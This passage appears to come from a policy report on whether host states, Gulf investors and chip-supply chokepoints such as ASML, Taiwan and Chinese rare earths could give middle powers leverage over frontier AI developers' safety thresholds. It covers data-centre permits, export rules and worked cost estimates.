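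Washington's threat against the host is stronger. If chips remain competitive for about five years, the site needs to replace a fifth of them each year, and a halt in shipments would soon make it less useful. Under the July rule, G42's and Core42's approvals also expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two become American companies or win approval again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners. Leber and colleagues expect this to give Washington more oversight of G42, so the United States would have authority over the site's landlord as well as its tenant.

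American policy has also been unstable. The Biden administration introduced worldwide chip controls in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind them. After the UAE rule of July 2026, the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November, according to *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026). The July rule did not cover Saudi Arabia, but Leber and colleagues expect the country to ask for similar treatment, which would make Humain's chip supply less dependent on individual licences.

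### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 made the Gulf a riskier place for developers to put computing power. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. The Straits Times reports that Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

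Emirati officials responded by reconsidering their original plan for a single campus of 10 square miles. According to people familiar with the project, the first phase will continue there with added protection, while the rest will probably be spread across the country. Officials have considered air defences, blast-resistant concrete, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Al-Eqtisadiah reports that construction continued in both countries, after companies in the UAE took steps to protect workers at the height of the war.

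These changes make a catastrophic loss less likely, but they also raise the host's costs. Leber and colleagues expect companies to be slow to invest in the region while the war continues. A developer that keeps spare capacity elsewhere in case of an Iranian strike could also use that capacity if the UAE tried to pressure it. The war has therefore improved the developer's alternatives to the UAE, though it also gave the UAE a chance to show Washington its military value.

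### Sovereign funds as shareholders

Gulf states also supply developers with money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor, has bought shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. MGX raised $49 billion through an AI fund in 2026 and wants more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly in talks to join a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

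The contracts behind these stakes are private, so any rights they give to vote or receive information are not publicly known. Voting rights would probably give investors little influence at OpenAI, because its non-profit foundation appoints the directors. Large investors in private companies often receive regular financial reports, but a right to see safety test results would be unusual.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the risk of influence in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wrote that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He regretted that the money would probably enrich dictators, but thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He wanted purely financial investment and planned to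 refuse any other commitments investors asked for. But he conceded that the prospect of money in later rounds could give investors some soft power and make their requests harder to resist.

The most plausible way for a fund to gain influence is the one Amodei concedes. The developer keeps what the fund has already paid for its shares, but the fund can decline to invest again. How much that matters depends on who else would buy. Suppose Gulf funds withdrew $10 billion from a round and the developer had to sell the same shares to others for 5% less. It would lose $500 million once, a quarter of what a stricter worldwide threshold would cost it in a single year. The funds would have far more influence if a developer was short of cash and had no other buyers.

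Gulf funds can also invest outside the American AI industry. The UAE's MGX recently increased its investment in a Paris data centre whose main user is Mistral, which Leber and colleagues interpret as an attempt to keep options outside the American and Chinese AI industries. This alternative makes a threat to withhold funding from an American developer more credible, but it gives the UAE less leverage over risk thresholds because Mistral trails the frontier.

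### G42's own thresholds

G42 is unusual among data-centre owners in having a safety framework. According to G42's summary, the framework has thresholds for biological threats and offensive cyber capabilities, and may later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. A model meets the biological threshold if it enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

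G42's framework has four levels each of safeguards against misuse and security for a model's weights. At the second level of safeguards, G42 monitors use in real time and filters prompts. At the third, it adds phased releases and tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. If a model nears a threshold, G42 promises to add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit deployment. According to METR, the framework also contains conditions for halting development. A board of G42's own executives and senior staff oversees compliance, with annual external reviews.

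METR and SaferAI helped G42 to write the framework, so SaferAI's later score of 90% for its commitments on sharing information deserves some caution.

G42's framework covers its own models, and nothing published extends it to the models that OpenAI will run in G42's buildings. Extending it would change little at first, because OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons already covers help for novices with a basic technical background, which is close to G42's wording. The framework is more useful as evidence that the UAE has people who could ask informed questions about a developer's safety report, as long as they work for a company that answers to the Emirati government. If G42 moves its headquarters to the United States to keep its chips, the UAE will no longer be its home government under the Seoul commitments.

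### Whether hosting could bring influence later

Advocates of Gulf leverage can point out that developers need more than chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists the main inputs to frontier AI as data, algorithms, advanced chips and data centres with enormous supplies of power. Of these, the United States has a monopoly only on the design of the chips. If developers run short of electricity at home, the Gulf could supply a growing share of what they need. The Emirati and Saudi plans add up to more than 11 GW, eleven times the first phase of Stargate UAE. *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, argues that the deals will probably shift the global balance of power, though it is not yet clear in whose favour.

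The July rule adds to this case. Leber and colleagues think Washington gave up control over computing power that might have become one of its most valuable geopolitical assets. A host that already has many chips, with no licence conditions on them, could hold out longer in a dispute.

The UAE could also start modestly, by asking OpenAI for a safety report on each model before its weights arrive and for prompt notice of any incident. This would be reasonable because OpenAI will have to store copies of its models' weights at the site to run them there, and Leber and colleagues warn that protecting weights in the Gulf from theft may become harder. The request would give the UAE influence at level 2 (disclosure and procedure) and would take OpenAI little extra work, since it already writes such reports for the EU. If several host states asked for the same documents, they could compare thresholds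 across developers. They might later refuse to power models that crossed an agreed threshold, and a developer would find it hard to avoid them all.

For now, a developer can easily avoid any one host state. Akimitsu measures concentration on an index in which 10,000 means a single supplier. The cloud platforms that host most large training runs score 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven companies. The index counts companies rather than host states, and several companies could depend on the same state. Still, it suggests that a developer in a dispute with Abu Dhabi could find hosting elsewhere.

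The UAE would have fewer alternative suppliers of chips. Lawfare argues that only the United States can supply advanced chips at scale, because export controls limit both the quantity and quality of the chips Chinese companies make. G42 has already changed its conduct to get access to American technology. In 2024 it sold its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance, which helped make possible Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes that the Biden administration supported that partnership. The sale was only a partial concession, since control of the Chinese assets passed to another investment vehicle under Sheikh Tahnoun.

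Gulf governments may not want stricter thresholds. A data centre earns less while a developer holds back a model, and a sovereign fund's shares in the developer lose value if it falls behind its rivals. Hosting gives the UAE a financial interest in the developer's growth that Uruguay never had in cigarette sales. The UAE might use any influence it gained over thresholds to get models released sooner.

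## Data-centre permits, grid connections and water limits

Most host states don't own data centres the way Abu Dhabi's G42 does, but they can still decide whether a company may build one. Every large site needs land and electricity, and many need a lot of water. Ireland, Singapore, Chile and Malaysia have used their control over these to block data centres or change their design. Companies usually accepted the conditions, built somewhere else, or did both. The conditions covered electricity, water and benefits to the local economy, and none applied to the AI models a site would train or run.

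### Where a host state can refuse

A host state can intervene at five main points:

- Land use. A planning authority can refuse permission to build, and a government that owns the land can decline to lease it.
- Grid connection. The grid operator can refuse to connect a site, or require it to bring its own generators.
- Water. A water authority can supply less than a company asks for.
- Environmental assessment. An agency can reject a project because of its likely effects, and residents can often challenge an approval in court.
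- Tax relief. A government can reserve tax breaks for companies that meet its conditions, though a company can escape the conditions by paying the tax.

Most of these powers are strongest before construction, when the company can still choose another country. Grid connections and water supplies are partial exceptions, because a site needs them for as long as it operates.

### Ireland

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). A study for the Irish government, KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026), puts installed capacity at 1,543 megawatts (MW), with more than 99% of it in and around Dublin.

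In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, told grid operators to connect a new data centre only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. They had to consider whether the local grid was already strained, whether the site would generate its own power and whether it could cut its demand on request. The CRU had rejected a moratorium as inappropriate, but the new criteria amounted to one in practice, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections*.

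Local planners also refused projects. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council rejected Google's plan to add a 72,400-square-metre data centre to its existing site, Euronews (2024) reported. The council's reasons included too little grid capacity and too little on-site renewable energy. It also objected that Google had no connection to the local district heating network, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google denied data center planning permission in Dublin, Ireland*.

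The CRU replaced its 2021 criteria in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generators or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it may draw from the grid. Within six years of starting up, it must also meet at least 80% of its annual demand from new renewable projects in Ireland. If its generators prove unreliable, the grid operator can reduce its connection, according to the law firm briefing *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (Arthur Cox, 2025). The smallest sites are exempt.

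Some investment has probably gone elsewhere. In July 2026, The Irish Times' *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub* (2026) described how access to power had reshaped the market. In November the head of a data-centre group, who has an interest in easier rules, complained that uncertainty was deterring investors, according to The Irish Times' *Muddled data centre policy is deterring high-tech investment, industry chief says* (2026). Companies are still interested in Ireland, however. KPMG cites a survey by the grid operator, EirGrid, which found potential demand for another 5.8 gigawatts by 2040, nearly four times what is there now. Expressing interest commits a company to little, so much of this may never be built.

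KPMG also says companies can leave Ireland because very large "hyperscale" sites, which make up 88% of Irish capacity, can serve Irish customers from elsewhere in the EU. Operators like Ireland for its skilled workers, undersea cables and cool climate, but they don't have to be there.

### Singapore

Singapore used its power as a landowner to limit data centres. In *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, Chan (2021), then trade minister, told parliament that the government had approved 768 MW of data centres on industrial state land in five years, up from 307 MW in the previous five. The government had therefore temporarily stopped releasing state land for data centres, and stopped companies from developing them on state land they already held. It had informed the industry of these restrictions in 2019.

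The review ended by January 2022, when Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data-centre capacity. In *Written reply to PQ on data centres*, Chan's successor, Gan (2022), said the government would be more selective and favour efficient sites that served its economic and strategic aims. It has since awarded capacity through competitions, the first of which offered 80 MW in 2022. The second opened in December 2025 with at least 200 MW. *Launch of Second Data Centre* (EDB, 2025), a fact sheet from Singapore's Economic Development Board, lists the criteria. At least half of a site's power had to come from approved green sources, and at least 80% of its electricity had to reach the computers, which leaves little for cooling. Applicants also had to propose contributions to the economy, such as research or training.

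More than 20 proposals competed for the 200 MW. In August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026). All four promised to exceed the minimum environmental requirements. Singapore could get more than it demanded because it had far less capacity than companies wanted.

A lot of investment moved across the border to the Malaysian state of Johor. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) puts Johor's gain from the pause at $35 billion. Johor's operating capacity grew from 10 MW in 2021 to more than 900 MW by the end of 2025, according to Lim's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired*. Johor also attracted investment because its electricity costs roughly half as much as Singapore's and its land is far cheaper. The rating agency Fitch expects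 much of the demand left unmet by the latest competition to move there too, according to BusinessToday's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

### Johor

Johor at first competed for data centres by offering faster approvals and full exemptions from taxes such as property and income tax. It became stricter as the sites began to strain its water and electricity supplies. In November 2025 it stopped approving two categories of data centre that can use up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). By then it had approved 51 projects.

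Nineteen data centres also asked the state for 73 million litres of treated water a day and got 21 million, about 1% of Johor's production, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026). The state's chief minister cited the figures as evidence of careful vetting. In October, however, a federal minister had warned that Malaysian states sometimes approve projects without considering whether they have enough water (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*).

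Companies have mostly adapted. In February 2026 about 50 people protested over dust and water outside the Chinese operator Zdata's construction site in Gelang Patah. Zdata told Reuters that its data centre uses only treated wastewater, and the Japanese company NTT plans a closed cooling system for its own site. Johor also had trouble with operators that reserved far more electricity than they used. Lim reports that they must now use at least 85% of the power they declared in their first four years or pay a penalty.

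There is little sign of companies leaving so far. Johor had 1,110 MW in operation by mid-2026 and another 602 MW under construction, and only 0.7% of its rentable space was vacant. An analyst quoted by AsiaOne thought investment might start going to countries such as Thailand. But Thai authorities have also temporarily halted many projects while they write national standards for power and water, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

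### Cerrillos, Chile

In Chile, residents and a court forced the change. Google obtained environmental approval in 2020 for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, when central Chile had been in drought for a decade. The centre's cooling system could have drawn 169 litres of water a second, or 14.6 million litres a day, about 70% of what Johor approved for nineteen data centres.

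Local campaigners challenged the approval. In February 2024 an environmental court in Santiago partly reversed it, because the assessment had not properly accounted for how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design. It did not announce a move to another country. Google began building a data centre in Uruguay in 2024, but it had been planning that one for years, so the Chilean ruling can't have been the reason.

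### What the conditions covered

The table lists the main conditions in the four countries.

| Subject | Ireland | Singapore | Malaysia | Chile (Cerrillos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Generators or storage to match demand | A fixed amount for each winner | Proof of supply, and a penalty for unused power (Johor) | – |
| Renewable energy | 80% within six years | At least 50% from green sources | Increasingly a condition of approval (Johor) | – |
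| Water | – | – | Smaller allocations, and a ban on the heaviest users (Johor) | Effects on the aquifer |
| Efficiency | – | A minimum standard | Vetting against global standards (Selangor) | – |
| Local economy | – | Research, training and partnerships | 30% local content (Selangor) | – |
| Model safety, testing or thresholds | None | None | None | None |

Planning decisions routinely consider noise, but it did not decide any of these cases. The last row is a null result for these four countries only. Another country may have put a safety condition in a permit, or agreed one privately with a company.

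Malaysia has come closest to regulating what data centres are used for. It has limited approvals for data centres unrelated to AI while giving AI projects priority, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). A government can therefore make a permit depend on the type of computing, but Malaysia has used this power to attract AI projects.

### Whether a safety condition could work

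#### Training and running models

A host country would have the most influence over a frontier model if the developer trained it there, but few developers train such models outside the United States and China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked was in the United States, 15% was in China and about 10% was in all other countries. Frontier training may be even more concentrated. xAI trains its models around Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. The policy analyst Anton Leicht expects the gap with the United States to persist, and writes in *Import Imperatives* that the most ambitious projects in middle powers promise only to match American capacity as it was a year earlier.

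Training is also easier to place abroad than many other kinds of computing. Lim reports that users can notice delays if a data centre is more than 50 to 100 kilometres away, which helps keep some sites close to Singapore. Training does not require quick responses to users, so a developer can choose a distant site with cheap power. Most of Johor's committed capacity is for storage and social media, although ByteDance, which also develops AI models, is the largest customer of the Chinese operators there.

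Developers can still train models above regulators' compute thresholds at smaller sites. Suppose one of Singapore's 50 MW awards went entirely to Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the site could power about 35,700 of them. At 40% of their peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, the chips would together perform about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. A training run would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about eight days and South Korea's threshold of 10^26 in under twelve weeks. A host therefore can't assume a site is harmless because it is small by American standards. But a developer that objected to the host's conditions could do the same work on a small part of a gigawatt site in Texas.

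If a data centre only runs finished models, the host country has little influence over how the developer tested them. It could more easily justify a condition that the developer protect the model weights stored there from theft than a condition on biological-weapons thresholds.

#### Legal competence

South Dublin's councillors and planners can decide whether a building suits the area, but not how much an AI model may help with a virus. If they refused permission for that reason, Google could ask a court to overturn the decision. Irish grid operators are just as restricted. Arthur Cox notes that EU law specifies the grounds for refusing a connection, and that the operator must give objective reasons. A safety condition would need a new law, but the EU's AI Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on developing and selling AI.

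Singapore has more freedom because it chooses among competing bids and already scores them on strategic value. It could give extra points to bidders whose customers share safety reports with the government. But its four latest winners are data-centre operators that don't develop frontier models. A winner would have to require the reports in its customer contracts, and a developer that objected could rent elsewhere. The same problem arises in Johor, where two operators, DayOne and Bridge, own at least 58% of the capacity in use.

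Ireland's grid policy would be a useful model for penalising developers that fail to submit safety reports. A planning authority normally decides once, before anyone has trained a model on the site, but an Irish grid operator gets yearly reports on renewable energy and can reduce a site's power if its generators fall short. A government with the legal authority could similarly require a safety report before each large training run and reduce the site's power if the developer didn't submit one. The operator can measure the site's electricity use but would need help from AI specialists to judge the report.

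#### Competition among hosts

A developer refused by one host would lose the time it takes to find another. The developer in the worked example makes a yearly profit of $20 billion. If the blocked site would have supplied 2% of its computing power, profit fell in proportion, and replacing the site took three months, refusal would cost it $100 million. A stricter worldwide threshold would cost it $2 billion every year, so it would go elsewhere rather than accept one. It would accept reports and inspections, which would cost $15 million a year, if it expected to use the site for less than about seven years.

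Three-month delays are also common. According to AsiaOne, the property company JLL estimates that 57% of data-centre projects worldwide were at least three months late last year, for reasons that included residents' objections, grid connections and equipment. Developers already have to plan for such delays, so a host would need to threaten something much worse.

### Joint conditions

Host governments could make their conditions harder to refuse by all setting the same ones. Singapore's pause might have driven less investment elsewhere if Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam had adopted the same limits. The three are close enough to compete for the same customers, and a company avoiding all of them might have to accept slower connections to Singapore. The EU could do this on a larger scale. Ireland alone can't keep a hyperscale data centre if the operator could serve the same customers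 from Spain, but a common EU rule would be harder to avoid because many customers prefer to keep their data in the EU.

Even a large group of host countries would probably be too weak to change a developer's worldwide threshold. Suppose the developer expected a stricter threshold to cost it $6 billion over three years. If it could replace lost computing power within a year, the hosts would have to withhold 30% of the computing power it uses to match that cost. Epoch estimated that all the countries outside the United States and China together had only about 10% of computing power. An American power shortage would raise that share and could also strengthen the Gulf states.

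Joint conditions are more promising at level 2 (disclosure and procedure), where a developer could meet even a single host's request with little difficulty. The group could require notice of large training runs, a minimum standard for protecting model weights, and a copy of the developer's safety framework.

Hosts have less reason to agree on safety than on water. Johor, Singapore and Ireland each became stricter without a treaty because their own grids, land or reservoirs were under strain, and voters notice water shortages. A host that insists on a safety report protects people everywhere, but it alone loses the investment if the company leaves. Someone would have to organise the hosts and persuade them not to undercut one another.

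### Offering permits in exchange for access

European governments could also offer fast permits and cheap power to developers that guarantee them access to frontier models. Demanding stricter risk thresholds as well would make the offer less attractive.

Leicht makes a strong case for the aim of this exchange, though he doesn't propose the exchange itself. He argues that middle powers can't build frontier models themselves and that their companies, public services and defences will suffer if they have to use weaker ones. Ordinary subscriptions give them little protection if a supplier raises its prices, diverts scarce computing power to other customers or cuts a country off. He recommends long-term agreements between governments and developers, backed by both domestic data centres and access to models hosted abroad. A country with more data centres of its own would be harder to pressure during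 a shortage, provided it could run more than one company's models on them.

An access agreement should be easier to get than a stricter threshold, because developers want to sell their models anyway. A promise to keep serving Europe when computing power is scarce would be a harder concession for them. That promise would not bind the US government, which had an Anthropic model suspended in June 2026. Offering cheap power would also be expensive for the host country. Ireland's grid can't easily supply data centres, so Ireland makes them pay for new generators, and a subsidy would shift part of that cost back to taxpayers or other customers.

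The two strategies conflict most over timing. A government that has given up land and electricity to get the newest models will want them quickly, and a stricter threshold could delay them. The government could reduce the conflict by using the same agreement to ask for test results before each release, so that it would know more about the models it was about to depend on.

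## Chip-making tools, memory chips and critical minerals

A developer can usually replace one host country with another, but some of the equipment used to make its chips has only one supplier. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan use them to make most of the world's AI processors. Both steps in the supply chain are chokepoints, meaning that they have one or very few suppliers and no quick substitute.

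Restricting the supply of chip-making tools, memory chips or critical minerals is the most serious threat a middle power can pose to a developer's business. But Dutch chip-making machines depend on American parts, Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, and a halt in supply could take years to slow a developer down. China won concessions from Washington in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports, but it could withstand American retaliation far better than the Netherlands could.

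### From silicon to AI processor

An AI processor starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto it. Acid or plasma then etches the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process many times. Printing smaller circuits requires light of a shorter wavelength. The Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use 193 nanometres. The factory then packages the processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running.

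| Step | Main suppliers | Rough time to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | Ten years or more |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany), 100% | Ten years or more |
| Most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | Four or five years for a new factory, longer to match Taiwan's output |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | Two or three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), 100% together | Two to four years for Micron to expand |
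| Wafers and photoresist | Mostly Japanese companies | One to several years, depending on the material |

Most of the percentages are from Akimitsu. Taiwan's 92% dates from a 2021 study, and the share is probably lower now because TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The times are estimates based on comparable projects. TSMC announced its Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. ASML started investing in EUV around 1996, and chipmakers first used the machines for mass production more than twenty years later. Canon has worked for years on a rival method that stamps circuits onto the wafer, but the stamps still wear out too quickly.

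### What ASML gave the Dutch government

The best test of a middle power's chokepoint so far is the negotiation between the US and Dutch governments over ASML's sales to China. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reconstructs it from interviews with senior former officials of both governments.

The Dutch company ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. In 2022 the United States also wanted to stop sales of the better DUV immersion machines. It restricted its own toolmakers first, in October, and told allies that this showed it had "skin in the game". The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and Dutch export controls followed in June. ASML kept shipping under Dutch licences for some months, and China's share of its sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. The Dutch government revoked some of those licences in January 2024, after American officials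 complained.

Dylan finds that the Dutch had less leverage than the concession and extra time they appeared to win would suggest. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to hurt Chinese chipmaking, and the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance. The United States could also have acted alone from the start under its foreign direct product rule, which lets the Commerce Department control goods made abroad with American technology. One former official called this rule a "pistol on the table". The American officials mostly explained their restraint by President Biden's commitment to alliances, and none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

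The Netherlands has little leverage over the United States through ASML because the company needs the United States to build its machines. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the EUV light source, another in San Jose makes tools for finding defects, and ASML's right to manufacture EUV machines comes from a licence granted by the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American customers, the US government could block the parts, and ASML might then have no machines to sell to anyone. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, so the damage would spread well beyond its own staff.

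Dylan concludes that a middle power needs to meet three conditions. It must control something that the leading power can't easily replace. Losing it must hurt the leading power more than withholding it hurts the middle power. And the middle power must be able to withstand retaliation, including in unrelated areas such as finance and defence. The Netherlands clearly meets only the first condition.

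The Dutch never tried to make such a threat, so former American officials never had to face one and may play it down. The talks were also about China, so they don't show how Washington would respond to a demand about AI safety. Washington would probably resist a demand about thresholds more, because it already wanted Dutch cooperation on China and has no comparable interest in letting the Dutch influence an American developer's thresholds.

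The dispute has since become harsher. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment. China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

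Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that Congress removed some restrictions from the bill after allies and American technology companies objected, though the revised version still covers DUV immersion machines throughout China. So the Netherlands can help to soften an American bill when American companies want the same thing, but frontier developers would be unlikely to join it in lobbying for a stricter risk threshold.

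### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan could hurt developers much sooner than the Netherlands, because it ships the processors themselves. It is also the least able to risk a quarrel with the United States, because it buys most of its weapons there and hopes for American help if China invades. Its chip industry is one reason for the United States to provide that help, and cutting off supply would give Americans a reason to move the industry elsewhere sooner.

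Two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and one of them has about 57% of the market. The third, Micron, is American. If South Korea cut off supply, Micron would gain customers, but it would need years to replace the Korean companies' output. South Korea also relies on American troops and nuclear weapons to deter North Korea.

Japan has used chip materials against South Korea in a political dispute. In July 2019, during an argument over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports of three materials, including a type of photoresist. Korean factories kept running while the government and companies invested in other sources. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new Korean president had proposed paying the compensation from a Korean fund. The change of president probably explains that concession better than the controls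 do. Japan had not got a quick result from its smaller neighbour, despite its dominant market share.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists ways Washington could retaliate: licence conditions on advanced processors, tighter rules in cloud contracts, tariffs on chips and pressure through security relationships. It argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their supplies as leverage, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. In its view, mutual dependence is better used as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

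A cut-off would also hurt allies before it affected any developer. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung, which sell to chip designers, which sell to the cloud companies that developers rent from. If the Dutch government blocked ASML's sales to TSMC to put pressure on OpenAI, the first losses would be in the Netherlands and Taiwan.

### How long a developer could carry on

Cutting off tools or memory reduces the number of new chips, but the chips already in data centres keep running. A simple example with mostly invented figures shows how much this matters.

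Suppose a developer has 1 million AI chips and receives 50,000 more a month, while chipmakers have 300 EUV machines and ASML adds 70 a year. According to Dylan, 70 is about ASML's real annual output. If chip output grows in line with the number of machines, the developer's monthly deliveries rise by about 11,700 chips each year. A factory needs six months to install a new machine, four to turn a wafer into processors, and two to package them with memory. Delivering the chips and setting them up takes another two months, so a machine that leaves the Netherlands today adds its first chips to the developer's data centres after 14 months.

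ASML could also stop servicing the machines, which need frequent work by trained engineers. Suppose output then falls each month by 5% of its original level. The table compares four kinds of cut-off, assuming no stockpiles. The shortfall is how many fewer chips the developer has than it would have had without the cut-off.

| What stops | First missing chips | Shortfall after 26 months | Time until shortfall reaches 10% |
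|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | After 14 months | 3% | About 43 months |
| Servicing of EUV machines | After 8 months | 21% | About 20 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | After 4 months | 54% | 6 to 7 months |
| Finished processors | After 2 months | 58% | 4 to 5 months |

In the worked example, a stricter worldwide threshold cost the developer a tenth of its profit, which makes the 10% shortfall in chips a useful comparison. If profit falls in proportion to chips, halting the supply of new machines would take more than three and a half years to cost the developer as much. Withholding servicing is a much stronger threat, and withholding memory chips or processors is stronger still.

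In every row, the developer keeps at least the million chips it started with, and it could train its next model on them by temporarily serving fewer customers. So no supplier could use these cut-offs to stop a model that was about to cross a threshold. A threat to future supply is better suited to a demand about future models, such as where the threshold should lie for the next generation (level 4 on the five-level scale), because the developer would have fewer chips to train them on.

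A shortage would affect all developers that buy from the same suppliers, so none of them would lose customers to the others. That would make the shortage easier to bear and might reduce their reason to give in. Chinese developers with access to domestic chips would lose less, and American companies would point this out to Congress.

### China's rare-earth controls

China showed in October 2025 that restricting the supply of rare earths can change American policy. These metals are used in the strong magnets in motors, hard drives and chipmaking equipment. China mines 69% of the world's supply and processes 90%, according to Akimitsu. On 9 October, China announced licensing rules that would have covered some foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It planned to review applications connected with advanced chips case by case.

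President Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States did the same with a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The United States also suspended port fees on Chinese ships and halved its 20% tariff over fentanyl.

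The rare-earth rules were only part of the reason for this outcome. China also promised to buy American soybeans and to act against fentanyl, and both governments wanted to avoid the new tariff. The suspension of the ownership rule is the clearest gain from the pressure, since Washington had issued the rule only a month earlier. Suspending its own recent rule was easier for the United States than accepting a new obligation would have been.

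China's restrictions can also weaken its leverage, because each one gives other countries a reason to find new sources. China began requiring export licences for gallium, a metal used in some chips, in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China then rose sharply. Akimitsu notes that higher prices make more deposits worth mining, and that Western refineries that process bauxite into alumina could recover gallium if they added the equipment. But new suppliers are vulnerable to low Chinese prices. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese material appeared.

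China meets all three of Dylan's conditions, at least for a while. Nobody else could process enough rare earths, a shortage would have stopped American factories quickly, and China could withstand retaliation because it has its own AI developers, a huge market and nuclear weapons. Unlike South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, it also doesn't depend on the United States for its defence.

The requests would also differ in who could grant them. Trump could suspend an export rule or a tariff on his own authority, but a private company sets its own thresholds. A middle power would have to persuade Washington, then rely on Washington to get the developer to change them. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that Washington could do so.

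### Cobalt, copper, nickel and helium

Several poorer countries mine metals used in data centres, but most send them abroad for processing. The table also includes Australia, Chile and Qatar, high-income countries that also export raw materials.

| Material | Main exporter outside China | Who refines it | Use in AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of the Congo, 73% of mining | China, 79% | Some backup batteries, tiny amounts in chips |
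| Copper | Chile, 23% of mining | China, 48% | Cables, transformers and cooling |
| Nickel | Indonesia, over half of mining | Largely Indonesia, often in Chinese-owned plants | Some batteries, steel parts |
| Lithium | Australia, about a third of mining, ahead of Chile with about a fifth | Mostly China | Backup and grid batteries |
| Helium | Qatar, about a third of supply in normal years | Qatar | Cooling wafers in chip factories |

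Akimitsu's rule is that a 1% rise in a material's price raises a product's cost by about θ%, where θ is the material's share of that cost. If cobalt accounted for 0.1% of the cost of a data centre, doubling the price of cobalt would make the data centre only about 0.1% more expensive. A mineral exporter can therefore hurt a developer only by making a material unavailable when the developer's suppliers have no substitute for it.

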